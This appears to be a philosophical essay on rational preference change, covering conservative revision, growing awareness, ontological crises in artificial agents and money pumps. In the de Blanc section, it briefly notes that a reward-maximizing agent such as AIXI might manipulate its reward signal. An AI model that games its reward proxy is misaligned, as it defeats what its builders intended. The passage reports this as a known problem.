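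Grüne-Yanoff concludes that we should count pairs, because how hard it is to revise a ranking depends on how many judgements change. But the number of changes is only a rough guide to difficulty. He points out that appetites and addictions can be very hard to give up, so reversing one craving may be harder than reversing many preferences about lunch. Pair counting also ignores how strong the preferences were. Grüne-Yanoff acknowledges that the Bayesian model contains information about strength and its connection to belief that the AGM model lacks.

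The smallest change also depends on which pairs the agent has compared. Suppose two diners both prefer Afghan and Chinese food to Bangladeshi. The second also prefers Afghan to Chinese, while the first has never compared those two. Both then come to prefer Bangladeshi to Afghan. The first diner can reverse that one preference and keep Chinese over Bangladeshi, so minimal change gives a single answer. If the second did the same, her preferences would form a cycle, so she must also reverse either Afghan over Chinese or Chinese over Bangladeshi. These two revisions are equally small, so minimal change doesn't decide between them.

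Grüne-Yanoff argues that Bradley's model cannot capture this distinction, even when it represents an agent by a set of desirability functions. His argument depends on an earlier stage of the example, at which the first diner's preferences were intransitive. At the stage described here they are only incomplete, so a set of functions, some ranking Afghan above Chinese and others the reverse, would represent them well enough.

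### Why keep old preferences?

In Grüne-Yanoff's version of conservatism, if someone prefers A to B and this is consistent with her other preferences, she is justified in keeping the preference until something defeats it. Better reasons against the preference than for it would defeat it, as would equally good reasons on each side if she could consistently give it up.

This principle permits her to keep an old preference. Grüne-Yanoff also makes the stronger claim that conservatism forbids unnecessary changes. For example, you may be justified in continuing to support your football team even if it wouldn't be irrational to switch. He needs the stronger claim to exclude the diner's largest repair, and he defends conservatism in three ways.

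His first defence is that revising preferences takes effort. The diner has to work out which of her preferences conflict, which quickly gets harder as the number of adjustments grows. She then has to live by the result, although a preference she has decided to give up may keep influencing what she does. This is a good practical reason to keep deliberate revisions small, but it is weaker when a change happens by itself. The traveller who woke up with her ranking reversed made no effort to reverse it, and going back to Monday's ranking might now take more effort than keeping the new one.

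Preferences are also worth keeping because they can preserve the results of past reasoning. You may have forgotten why you prefer one bank to another, but if you once spent a weekend comparing them, your preference reflects what you concluded. How strongly this supports keeping a preference depends on how good the reasoning was. Once the conservationist notices the danger to native plants, her earlier reasoning no longer gives her much reason to prefer releasing the moth.

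Grüne-Yanoff's remaining defence is that people need stable preferences. Their preferences are part of who they are, and they make long-range plans that they regularly check against what they currently want. A person whose preferences kept changing unnecessarily could hardly plan. This seems right about large or frequent changes. But someone can reverse her view of Bangladeshi food without disturbing any plan or becoming a different person, and pair counting gives that reversal as much weight as a change in whether she wants children.

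Most people have these reasons for not changing their preferences needlessly. The reasons do not show that someone who makes a needless change and willingly accepts the disadvantages has made a mistake in reasoning.

### When a larger change is better

Grüne-Yanoff concedes that similarity between alternatives can justify a larger revision. Suppose the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef, and the Chinese restaurant is quite different. If the diner comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan, she may have reason to prefer Chinese to Bangladeshi too. He says the repair Hansson rejected would then be the best.

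The example does not quite support this. The diner can put Chinese above both of the others and still prefer Afghan to Bangladeshi. That is one of the two smallest repairs, so similarity only breaks the tie between them. To justify reversing all three pairs, she also needs a reason to put Bangladeshi above Afghan. A bad Afghan meal could provide one. It might greatly lower her opinion of the Afghan restaurant and, because the two places have similar cooking, also lower her opinion of the Bangladeshi one, but by less. She could then reasonably rank Chinese first, Bangladeshi second and Afghan last.

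Grüne-Yanoff replies that conservatism allows for such cases, because the similarity gives the diner a reason that defeats her old preference. He admits that the AGM model cannot easily include a condition such as "if you change your mind about one pair, change it about the other". This reply saves the principle but makes it less informative, since the diner should now avoid a larger change only if she has no reason to make it, and she cannot find out whether she has a reason by counting pairs.

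### Taking the new preference as given

Grüne-Yanoff puts conservatism third among the requirements. The new ranking must first be consistent and include the new preference, and only then be close to the old one. If closeness came before including the new preference, the diner should keep her old ranking, which was consistent and is at distance 0 from itself. The reasons for conservatism also favor refusing the new preference, since refusing would save effort, preserve her past reasoning and keep her preferences stable. She therefore needs some other reason to accept it.

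Hansson's theory is not meant to provide that reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes forming a preference as a result of some experience from making the further changes needed to restore consistency, and his model covers the second. Haret and Wallner similarly accept new preferences as if they came from an authoritative source.

This limits what we can conclude from the theory about the traveller whose ranking of Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam reversed overnight. If the only input was a new preference for Amsterdam over Cardiff, she changed more than she had to. But Hansson also allows several new preferences as inputs at once. If the inputs were new preferences for Amsterdam over Bangkok and for Bangkok over Cardiff, the reversed ranking is the only consistent one that includes both, and she made the smallest change available. Her Monday and Tuesday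 rankings are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell whether she violated conservatism without deciding which of her new preferences were inputs and which were adjustments.

Wolfgang Spohn's objection in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail* (2009) also depends on the origin of a new preference. He considers a person who foresees that her preferences may change and has to decide what to do about it. Economists usually represent her situation with a decision tree in which each possible later stage of her life has its own probabilities and utilities. Spohn argues that two situations can have the same tree but call for different choices.

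In one of Spohn's examples, a beautiful brochure has convinced him that a holiday is worth €3,000. He can commit himself to booking it in the morning, or sleep on it, with an even chance that he will no longer want to go. In the other, he is about to walk down a street of hawkers whose goods he thinks are worth less than €5. He can ignore them, or listen, with an even chance that they will talk him into wanting to buy something. In each case he can protect his present preference or risk reversing it. Spohn finds it reasonable to sleep on the holiday but ignore the hawkers, though he does not think either case has an objectively right answer. He suggests that the tree leaves out whether he will be in a better or worse position to judge later.

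Spohn has another pair of examples, this one about beliefs, but it supports his objection less well than the holiday and the hawkers do. A patient can take a test that may show whether he has a disease. A traveller whose train leaves at either 8 or 11 can neglect to write down the two times, and may then forget one of them. Each has a quarter chance of becoming certain of one possibility, a quarter chance of becoming certain of the other, and an even chance of staying unsure. It makes sense to take the test and to write down the times. But the test would make the patient certain of the truth, whereas forgetting could make the traveller certain of the wrong time. Spohn's tree gives becoming certain of the wrong possibility a probability of zero, which is correct only for the patient. If the traveller is as likely to forget the right time as the wrong one, then with Spohn's utilities the test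 raises expected utility from 0 to 1, while the risk of forgetting lowers it from 0 to −1, so an ordinary calculation can distinguish the two cases.

Spohn is criticising models of foreseen change, but a similar problem arises for Hansson's theory, which concerns changes that have already begun. Suppose a hawker has talked someone into preferring a carving to keeping her €5. On the conservative approach, she should adjust her other preferences to fit this one, just as if she had come to want the carving after a good night's sleep.

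Cadilhac and colleagues respond to Spohn by giving the agent a further preference for being reasonable. Supposing he is reasonable and wants the holiday, he prefers to wait. Supposing he is reasonable and does not want the hawkers' goods, he prefers not to listen. These preferences represent the difference between the two cases, but the modeller has to supply the right answer for each. They don't explain why waiting is reasonable in one case and listening is unreasonable in the other.

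### Adding a new alternative

Addition is the operation closest to discovering a new possibility. If the diner ranks Afghan over Bangladeshi over Chinese and a Danish restaurant opens, she can put it in any of four places without changing an old preference. Each choice adds three new pairs to her ranking and removes none, so all four are equally close to her old ranking. Conservatism requires her to keep her old preferences but doesn't determine where she should rank the new restaurant.

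The conservationist, by contrast, has discovered a new possible result of an option she already had. Hansson's addition operation would put "cactus gone, native plants eaten" into a ranking of outcomes, but it would not determine how she should change her ranking of the two options. If we say instead that she has revised her ranking to put pulling up plants first, we assume the preference we wanted to assess.

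Cadilhac and colleagues deal with such cases more directly. They study decisions where nobody can list all the possibilities in advance. For example, players of the board game The Settlers of Catan can propose trades with any conditions they like, so a player may receive an offer she had never imagined. Cadilhac and colleagues represent preferences with a *CP-net*, a diagram of which preferences depend on which circumstances. Each feature of an outcome has a table of preferences, which may depend on other features. When a revision creates a conflict, the agent changes as few preferences as possible. If two options change equally few, she gives up preferences that depend on other features before preferences about those features.

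In the main example, someone prefers coffee to tea and fish to soup, and has never heard of turmeric. She then eats a delicious soup, asks what is in it and discovers that she loves turmeric. She now prefers soup to fish whenever turmeric is available. Her preference for coffee over tea does not depend on turmeric, so it stays the same. She also still prefers fish to soup, but only on the supposition that there is no turmeric.

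Cadilhac and colleagues keep this conditional preference because turmeric has given her no reason to change it. If she also came to prefer soup without turmeric, she would have changed her mind about something she could already describe before the discovery. That may happen, but the discovery does not require it. They prove more generally that when a new factor reverses an old preference, the agent keeps the old preference on the supposition that the factor is absent.

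This has some appeal in the conservationist's case because she does not have to discard her earlier reasoning. She can still prefer releasing the moth on the supposition that it will leave native plants alone, and prefer pulling up the cactus on the supposition that it won't.

However, she has to choose before she knows what the moth will eat, so she also needs to know how likely the damage is and how bad it would be. Cadilhac and colleagues combine the CP-net with a separate model of beliefs, and they let a change in expected utilities overturn a preference. But infinitely many utility functions fit the same CP-net, because it represents which outcomes she prefers but not by how much. She also has to find a probability for a possibility that had none before.

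## Comparing old and new preferences when the possibilities change

To judge how far the conservationist's ranking has changed, we have to decide which new outcomes to compare with which old ones. Her old table contained "cactus gone", while her new one contains "cactus gone, native plants unharmed" and "cactus gone, native plants eaten". If the old outcome was the unharmed one under a shorter name, she has kept her view of it and added a worse outcome. If the old outcome covered both new ones, she has learned that an outcome she liked includes one she dislikes.

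The idea that new preferences should cohere with old ones has no content without a way of matching outcomes. The traveller ranked Cardiff over Bangkok over Amsterdam on Monday and reversed the order on Tuesday. If we match Tuesday's Amsterdam with Monday's Cardiff, and Tuesday's Cardiff with Monday's Amsterdam, the two rankings agree. Nobody would accept this match, because the cities haven't changed. But the axioms of rational preference can't rule it out, since they concern only the pattern of a ranking, and any two strict rankings of three things have the same pattern. We need something other than the axioms to match Tuesday's Cardiff with Monday's, and matching outcomes is harder when an agent has changed the way she describes the world.

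### Expansion and refinement

Steele and Stefánsson describe someone who rents a flat, has heard that the rent may go up, and is thinking of buying a place instead. She mainly wants to make ends meet. She can keep renting or buy, and she thinks the flat will be available either at a higher rent or for no more than she pays now, so she considers four possibilities.

She then realizes that the landlord might sell the flat, which would leave her suddenly homeless if she were still renting. This is an *expansion*, because it adds possibilities outside the old ones, bringing the total to six. Next she hears that the central bank may raise interest rates. That matters to her only if she buys, so it splits each of the three buying possibilities in two, which is a *refinement* and brings the total to nine. One discovery can also be both an expansion and a refinement.

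Steele and Stefánsson distinguish pure expansion from refinement using *basic propositions*, which are simple statements without "not", "and" or "or". The length of a possibility is the number of basic propositions that are true in it. In a pure expansion, there are more possibilities but none is longer than before. For example, "she rents, landlord sells" has two basic propositions, as "she rents, rent higher" did. In a refinement, some possibilities become longer, such as "she buys, rent higher, interest higher", which has three.

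In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson model a possibility as an assignment of true or false to every basic proposition the agent is aware of. When she becomes aware of another proposition, every possibility has to assign a value to that too, so strictly speaking the old and new sets of possibilities have no members in common. Steele and Stefánsson therefore describe even ordinary awareness growth as replacing the whole space of possibilities with a new one.

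A natural way to match the two spaces is to delete the new proposition from a new possibility and see which old one remains. The economists Heifetz, Meier and Schipper use a projection of roughly this kind. It works well for the interest rate, since deleting "interest higher" from "she buys, rent higher, interest higher" leaves a possibility the renter already had. But deleting "landlord sells" from "she rents, landlord sells" leaves only "she rents", which doesn't specify the level of the rent. She never treated that as a complete possibility, so the new outcome has no old counterpart.

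Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, matches old and new outcomes from an observer's point of view. He assumes a stock of "objective" outcomes and treats each outcome the agent distinguishes as a set of them. An outcome in her old ranking is the same as one in her new ranking if the two sets are the same. The agent needn't think of outcomes as sets herself. She may regard "having close friends" as a single outcome, unaware of the countless ways of having them that an observer could list. An observer who lists the objective outcomes differently may therefore match her old and new outcomes differently.

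Matching old and new possibilities by their wording is no safer. Steele and Stefánsson discuss a case in which you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Someone then suggests that they are planning your surprise party, which you had not considered, and an affair now seems less likely to you relative to a warm friendship. This conflicts with Reverse Bayesianism, the rule that the relative probabilities of old possibilities stay the same when new ones are discovered. A defender of the rule could reply that "they are having an affair" now expresses a different proposition, so no old probability has changed.

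Steele and Stefánsson find this reply ad hoc. They seem right about the affair, since the same facts would make the suspicion true as before. The reply would also excuse any change, because we could always say that someone who seems to have changed her mind is only considering a different proposition. However, Steele and Stefánsson agree that new possibilities alter how an agent understands her old propositions. They think this leaves no clear line between the beliefs that a discovery directly affects and the rest, and conclude that there is no general notion of conservative change when awareness grows.

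### Placing a new outcome

Suppose renting at the same rent or less is worth 14 to the renter, renting at a higher rent is worth 8, and buying is worth 10 whatever happens to the flat she leaves. Before she thinks of the sale, she considers the two rents equally likely, so renting is worth 11 and she prefers it to buying.

When she thinks of the sale, she gives it a probability of 0.2 and divides the remaining 0.8 equally between the two rents. If *s* is the value of renting when the landlord sells, renting as a whole is now worth

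0.4 × 14 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × *s* = 8.8 + 0.2*s*.

She can keep all her old preferences between outcomes and still give *s* any value. Even the new outcome's place in her ranking doesn't settle what to do. Homelessness is her worst outcome whether *s* is 7 or −4, but renting is worth 10.2 if *s* is 7, so she still prefers it, and 8 if *s* is −4, so she prefers to buy. Both new rankings are coherent and preserve her old ranking of outcomes.

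If she cares only about making ends meet, *s* is determined by her fundamental preferences and her beliefs, including her estimates of what a hotel and a new deposit would cost. But leaving the flat might also mean leaving neighbours she had never thought of living without, and then she may have to form a new preference. Economists who want the old ranking to determine more of the new one add an axiom that links the two, as Karni and Vierø (2012) do.

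If *s* is −4, even the claim that she has kept her old preferences depends on how we match them with her new ones. She used to prefer renting to buying on the supposition that the rent would not go up, since renting was then worth 14 and buying 10. That supposition covered only cases where the flat stayed available at the same rent or less. Now it also covers cases where the landlord sells. On that supposition the chance of a sale is 0.2/0.6, or a third, and renting is worth ⅔ × 14 + ⅓ × (−4) = 8, so she prefers to buy. She has therefore reversed a conditional preference if we match her old and new preferences by the sentence "the rent does not go up", but not if we match them by the cases that the sentence used to cover.

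### An outcome that turns out to be two

With renting worth 8 and buying worth 10, the renter plans to buy. Then she hears about interest rates and sees that buying covers two different outcomes. Buying is worth 15 if rates stay down and 0 if they rise. If *q* is the probability that rates stay down, supposing that she buys, then by Jeffrey's averaging formula buying is worth

15 × *q* + 0 × (1 − *q*) = 15*q*.

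If *q* is 2/3, buying is still worth 10, and the discovery doesn't change her choice. If *q* is 1/2, buying is worth 7.5, which is less than renting. The ranking reverses whenever *q* is below 8/15.

The renter may want exactly what she wanted before. Suppose her figure of 10 was an overall impression of how the homeowners she knows manage their bills. Two-thirds of them have had low rates and are comfortable, while the others are struggling, but she had never sorted them into these groups. Once she does, she realises that her own chance of low rates is only a half, so her impression came from a group that has done better than she can expect to. She gives up her preference for buying, which was a derived preference, without changing how much she minds being short of money.

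One might still want a requirement connecting the 10 with the 15 and the 0. One of Dietrich's rules requires outcomes that remain the same to keep their relative distances in utility. In this example, the rule constrains the values of renting at each rent but not the value of an outcome that has split. An agent could value the unsplit outcome at 10 and its two parts at 3 and 1 without breaking the rule. Dietrich's stronger "classical" condition requires the value of a coarse outcome to be an average of the values of its parts, with fixed weights. If the parts are worth 15 and 0, the weights must be 2/3 and 1/3 for these to average to 10. Dietrich questions how plausible this condition is, since someone able to evaluate the parts so precisely should have been able to notice them.

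London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, propose a looser connection for an agent who knows that she may come to see an option in more detail. They require its present value to equal the value she expects it to have after she has thought further. For example, if she thinks buying is equally likely to end up worth 7.5 or 12.5 to her, she should value it at 10 now. She has made no mistake if she later values it at 7.5. (They treat expansion similarly, as splitting a catch-all that stands for options not yet considered.) The requirement does not limit how far the value may move, and it doesn't apply to a renter who never suspected there was anything more to think about.

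Averaging is appropriate here because the renter cannot control interest rates. If she had discovered that she could choose between a fixed-rate loan worth 15 and a variable-rate loan worth 0, she could take the better one and compare 15 with 8. London and Mohseni's main example also involves newly discovered options that the agents can choose between. An arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and neither sees any advantage in sharing it over fighting for all of it. Then they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds, to grow more of the fruit, and the baker wants the rind for pastries. Giving the arborist the seeds and the baker the rind is better for both than fighting, and the reverse division is worse for both. London and Mohseni call this refining one's values, but fundamental preferences need not change, since the arborist could have wanted to grow the tree from the beginning.

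An observer may not be able to distinguish the renter's refinement from a change of values. A second renter might also have valued buying at 10 and renting at 8. Had she thought about interest rates, she would have valued buying at 10 whether they rose or not. Then a relative goes bankrupt, and she begins to dread large repayments and take great comfort in small ones. She now values buying at 0 if rates rise and 15 if they don't, thinks the two equally likely, and prefers to rent. Her fundamental preferences have changed and the first renter's have not, but both women went from preferring to buy to preferring to rent.

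An observer could distinguish them by how each woman would have ranked the two versions of buying before the change. But neither had such a ranking, and asking for one would have drawn her attention to interest rates and so brought about the refinement. The observer may be able to learn more from the reasons the women give or from how they react to other debts.

### Losing a concept

After an expansion or a refinement, an agent can still describe everything she used to rank. In a *replacement of concepts*, she gives up some of the terms in which she stated her old preferences, and her new possibilities may neither include the old ones nor subdivide them. Steele and Stefánsson model only growth, but they mention an example from Hansson in which someone who believed in homeopathy discovers that it has only a psychological effect and stops counting it among the physical treatments for her condition.

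Losing that option need not disturb her much. If she preferred the homeopathic remedy to a tablet because she thought it would cure her headaches, the preference was derived. She still wants to be rid of her headaches, so she can rank the remaining treatments by the same standard.

Losing the object of a fundamental preference is more serious. *Ontological crisis*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, gives the example of a believer who loses her faith in God and finds that her old goals have become obsolete or even nonsensical. How much she loses depends on how her preferences were connected. If she wanted to obey God because God commands the good, she can still want the good, though she has to find another guide to it. If she wanted to do good only because God commands it, she has lost her reason to do good.

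If she becomes certain that God does not exist, she still understands her old preference and can keep it: she would rather obey God than disobey, supposing that there is a God. But the preference no longer helps her choose, because none of her options gives her any chance of obeying God. If she instead concludes that the idea of God makes no sense, she cannot state the preference in terms she accepts, so she could not comply with a norm that required her to keep it.

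She could look for a substitute for obeying God, such as following her conscience or her church's teaching. She used to believe that both led to obeying God, but they may now conflict. If she always assumed that they agreed, she can't use her old ranking to choose between them.

### De Blanc's map between models

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) proposed a mechanical way of finding such substitutes for artificial agents whose programmers assign utilities to the states of a model of the world. For example, programmers might give an agent a model based on classical physics and the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defining temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces this model with a quantum one that doesn't refer to atoms, its utility function no longer applies to anything in its model.

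Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever model it uses. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which tries to maximise a reward signal, works this way. De Blanc rejects this approach because an agent's builders care about what it does to the world. The signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent might manipulate it.

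His own method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action, a model gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. For each state, it gives the probabilities of what the agent will observe. The old and new models have different states but the same actions and observations, and de Blanc uses these to connect them. He looks for a map φ that assigns to each new state *n* a probability distribution over the old states *o*. The new utility of *n* is then the average of the old utilities:

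U₁(*n*) = Σₒ φ(*o* | *n*) · U₀(*o*).

To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a second map, from old states to new ones. A good pair of maps lets either model simulate the other. If we translate a state of the new model into the old model, predict there what an action will do, and translate the result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and corresponding states should lead to similar observations. He scores each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total divergence.

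He tried this on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four places. It can move left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points. The search stopped at several different solutions, and the best was approximately this:

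| Place in the new model | Corresponding place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

Only the new right end corresponds to the old right end, so it has a utility of 1 and every other place has 0. The agent should go to the right end, as most people would expect.

Other goals are harder to translate. If the agent had wanted to stand at place 3 of the old corridor, the map would give a utility of 1 to place 4 and about ½ to place 3. This translation is good if the goal was to stand one step from the right end, but bad if it was to stand two steps from the left end. Both descriptions fit the same place in the four-place corridor, and the old utility function did not record which one mattered.

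The axioms of rational preference cannot rule out a mistaken translation, because any assignment of utilities to the five places, even one that sends the agent to the left end, gives it a coherent ranking of the places and of lotteries over them. De Blanc gets a more definite answer by also requiring that the map depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone labels their states, and that it be nearly an exact match when the models have nearly the same structure. He defends these requirements on the ground that both models describe the same reality. But a programmer who uses his method is still choosing to match states by their role in prediction and to give each new state the average value of the old states it resembles.

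The averaging step would not work for the renter. If the map sends both versions of buying to her old outcome "she buys", both get the value 10. She would then be indifferent to whether interest rates rise, and buying would be worth 10 however likely a rise was. To assign the two versions 15 and 0, she has to go back to what she wanted from buying, which a utility function over her old outcomes does not include.

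De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. Even in some simple cases, the structure of the models does not determine the map. Suppose a robot wants a lamp in a sealed box to be on. Pressing a button switches the lamp between on and off, and the robot can never see the result. Its old model has the states "on" and "off", and its new one has the states "current" and "no current". We would match "current" with "on", but matching "current" with "off" predicts every observation and the effect of every action equally well. If the robot believes that current is flowing, it should leave the button alone under the first match and press it under the second.

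## Money pumps against an agent whose preferences change

An agent who acts on one ranking today and the opposite ranking tomorrow can lose money by paying for a swap and then paying again to undo it. Perhaps such a loss shows that the change of ranking was irrational. If so, we could judge the change irrational without a general theory of which new preferences fit which old ones.

Suppose the traveller has a ticket for a week in Amsterdam in June. On Monday she would rather go to Cardiff and would pay up to €10 to change. A dealer offers her a Cardiff ticket for her Amsterdam ticket and €1, and she accepts. By Tuesday her ranking has reversed, and she would pay up to €10 to go to Amsterdam instead. The dealer offers her old ticket back for the Cardiff ticket and another €1, and she accepts again. She now has the ticket she started with and €2 less.

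The table gives the value of each result to her in euros, counting the city she likes less that day as 0.

| What she does | What she ends up with | Value on Monday | Value on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the first trade | Amsterdam | 0 | 10 |
| Accepts only the first trade | Cardiff, €1 less | 9 | −1 |
| Accepts both trades | Amsterdam, €2 less | −2 | 8 |

Accepting both trades is worse than refusing both, by her Monday ranking and by her Tuesday ranking. Each comparison uses only one day's ranking, so we don't have to convert Monday's scale into Tuesday's, which the representation theorems don't justify. We need only assume that she prefers more money to less on both days.

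### One loss or an endless series

The usual target of a money pump is someone with cyclic preferences at a single time. *Money-Pump Arguments* begins with a professor in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays a lot more. But he prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, and the full professorship to the associate one, because each step up brings more prestige for slightly less money. The dean charges him a $20 bribe for each change of contract. After three changes, the professor has his original offer and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the process.

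The dealer cannot repeat these trades with the traveller, because after Tuesday's trade she has the ticket she prefers and would not pay to give it up. If he knew how much each swap was worth to her, he could charge just under €10 on each day, so a single reversal could cost her almost €20. To get more, he would have to wait for her to change her mind again. The professor can keep losing money without changing his mind, as long as his preferences stay cyclic as he gets poorer.

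The professor's three preferences conflict with one another while he holds them all. But the traveller's Monday and Tuesday rankings are each coherent, so anyone who thinks she is irrational has to find the fault in the change between them.

### What the traveller and the dealer know

The traveller buys the Cardiff ticket because she does not expect to change her mind. If she knew on Monday that she would change it and that the dealer would be back, she could see that buying the Cardiff ticket would leave her with the Amsterdam ticket and €2 less, so she would refuse.

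She may also think that a change of mind is possible but not certain. If its probability is *p*, accepting Monday's trade is worth

9 × (1 − *p*) + (−2) × *p* = 9 − 11*p*

by her Monday ranking. This is more than 0 whenever *p* is below 9/11, or about 82%. With a 30% chance of changing her mind, the trade is worth €5.70 to her. She has good reason to accept it, though three times in ten she will end up paying €2 for nothing.

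Wlodek Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, requires that the agent know at least as much as the person exploiting her, including his plan. Otherwise she might lose only because he is better informed, which can happen to anyone. For example, a dealer might notice that a traveller changes her mind every Tuesday when she has not noticed it herself. If he knows no more than she does and neither of them expects the change, he has no plan to exploit her. He sells her a ticket on Monday and profits by chance when she changes her mind on Tuesday. Railways and airlines make money from exchange fees in much the same way, and their customers need not be irrational.

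The traveller could have lost the same €2 because of a weather forecast. Suppose she buys the Cardiff ticket on Monday, learns on Tuesday that storms are heading there, and pays to change back. Here too, she would have done better to refuse both trades. But nobody would say that she should have kept preferring Cardiff after reading the forecast, or that she was wrong to act on what she knew on Monday. So ending up worse off than if she had refused every trade does not show that an agent is irrational. It would be more worrying if she could foresee a certain loss and still went ahead.

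### Planning for a change of mind

In the 1950s the economist Robert Strotz studied people who foresee that they will not stick to their plans. Such a person can commit herself in advance or settle for the best plan she will actually follow. Another economist, Peter Hammond, gave a standard example in 1976. A potential addict would most like to try a drug and then stop. Her second choice is never to try it, and her last is to become addicted. But once she has tried the drug, she will prefer to continue. Decision theorists distinguish three ways she might choose.

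- A *naive* chooser picks the plan she likes best without asking whether she will carry it out. She tries the drug, intending to stop, and becomes addicted.
- A *sophisticated* chooser first predicts what she would do at each later point and then makes the best choice she can given those predictions. She never tries the drug. Working back from the last choice to the first in this way is called *backward induction*.
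- A *resolute* chooser picks the plan she likes best and carries it out, even if she would otherwise prefer to depart from it. She tries the drug and stops.

The philosopher Edward McClennen, who developed the idea of resolute choice, argued that it is better than sophistication. The traveller's tickets illustrate one reason. If she is sophisticated and foresees Tuesday's reversal, she refuses Monday's trade and keeps Amsterdam, which is worth 0 to her that day. If the dealer also sells a non-exchangeable Cardiff ticket for €2 extra, she can go to Cardiff with €3 less, which is worth 7 by her Monday ranking. She therefore pays €2 to remove the option of exchanging her ticket, which she would otherwise use.

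A resolute traveller buys the ordinary Cardiff ticket and keeps it. She goes to the same city as the sophisticated traveller and has €2 more, which is better on both the Monday and Tuesday rankings. A resolute chooser considers the sophisticated traveller's extra €2 a waste, because it buys only protection from her own later choice.

But the resolute traveller has to keep the Cardiff ticket on Tuesday, when she would rather have Amsterdam. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, describes two ways she might manage this. Adopting the plan might change her later preferences, or her commitment to it might take precedence over them. If the plan changes her preferences, the reversal never happens and she has no conflict to resolve. Rabinowicz reads McClennen as favouring the second explanation. On this reading, the traveller should follow the plan if it is a reasonable compromise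 between her earlier and later selves that benefits both.

Whether the plan to buy Cardiff and keep it is such a compromise depends on what she would have done without it. If she would have bought the non-exchangeable ticket, the plan is also better by her Tuesday ranking, since she gets the same trip and has more money. But if no such ticket is on sale, she would have kept Amsterdam, and the plan sacrifices what she wants on Tuesday to what she wanted on Monday, since on Tuesday Amsterdam is worth 10 and Cardiff with €1 less is worth −1.

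Some people must choose whether to bind their future selves years in advance. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Fernando, who can irreversibly arrange for 10% of his pension payments to go to effective charities once he retires. He wants this now, but he expects that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. He would not need a binding arrangement if he could trust himself to keep donating, but it's hard to see why he would be irrational to follow the wishes he has in retirement.

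Rabinowicz thinks that the ability to stick to a plan is worth having but that rationality does not require it. He holds that the rationality of a decision depends on what the agent believes and values when she makes it. He recommends what he calls *wise choice* instead of sophistication or resoluteness. A wise chooser considers only plans she expects to carry out if she adopts them. A strong-willed traveller can consider "buy Cardiff and keep it", while a weak-willed one has to leave it out but can still choose rationally from her remaining plans.

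The case for sticking to the plan may be stronger if Tuesday's ranking is only a temptation. In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) treats temptations as temporary shifts in preference and argues that the usual case for resisting them fails if an agent's actions are judged by her preferences. If they are judged by her more basic desires instead, a tempted preference can misrepresent those desires, and when it does, she has a straightforward reason not to act on it. For example, if the traveller wants a quiet week and reversed her ranking after hearing a friend's lively stories about Amsterdam, she has a reason to keep the Cardiff ticket. She no longer has that reason if she has stopped wanting a quiet week.

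### Exploiters who do not go away

For some years many philosophers thought that foresight protects even people with cyclic preferences from money pumps. Suppose the professor knows that the dean will make up to three offers and will stop as soon as he refuses one. He also knows that if he held the associate contract, he would pay to get the full professorship back, so accepting the second offer would leave him with his original job and $60 less. He prefers the assistant professorship to that, so he accepts the first offer and refuses the second, paying $20 for a job he prefers to the one he had.

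Rabinowicz found that this protection fails if the exploiter is persistent. Suppose the dean will see the professor three times and will repeat any offer that he refuses. At the last meeting the professor will accept whatever the dean offers, since he prefers it and no more offers will follow. The same reasoning leads him to accept at the second meeting, whatever happened at the first. So if he accepts at the first meeting, he will make three changes and end up with the full professorship and $60 less. If he refuses, he will make two and end up with the associate professorship and $40 less. He prefers the full professorship even at an extra $20, so he accepts every time, even though he foresees the outcome.

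A critic can object that this reasoning requires the professor to trust his own rationality too much, since he has to assume that he would choose rationally at the later meetings even if he had already chosen irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem with a pump in which every rational choice ends the dealings. In an example from *Money-Pump Arguments*, adapted here to the professor's contracts, the dean first asks for $20 to let the professor keep his full professorship. If he refuses, the dean will offer him an associate professorship instead, and if he refuses that, an assistant professorship. He would accept the assistant professorship at the last stage, so he would accept the associate professorship at the stage before. Since he prefers keeping the full professorship and losing $20 to the associate professorship,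 he pays at once to keep the contract he already has.

The dealer cannot exploit the traveller by repeating an offer she refused, because by Tuesday she will no longer want Cardiff. But a slightly different scheme works. Suppose she has a week booked in each city and values a second week in a city as much as the first. On Monday the dealer offers to change her Amsterdam week into a second Cardiff week for €1. On Tuesday, whatever she did on Monday, he will offer to change one Cardiff week into an Amsterdam week for €1. She knows all this, and that her ranking will reverse.

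| Monday's offer | Tuesday's offer | What she ends up with | Value on Monday | Value on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Refuses | One week in each | 10 | 10 |
| Accepts | Refuses | Two weeks in Cardiff, €1 less | 19 | −1 |
| Refuses | Accepts | Two weeks in Amsterdam, €1 less | −1 | 19 |
| Accepts | Accepts | One week in each, €2 less | 8 | 8 |

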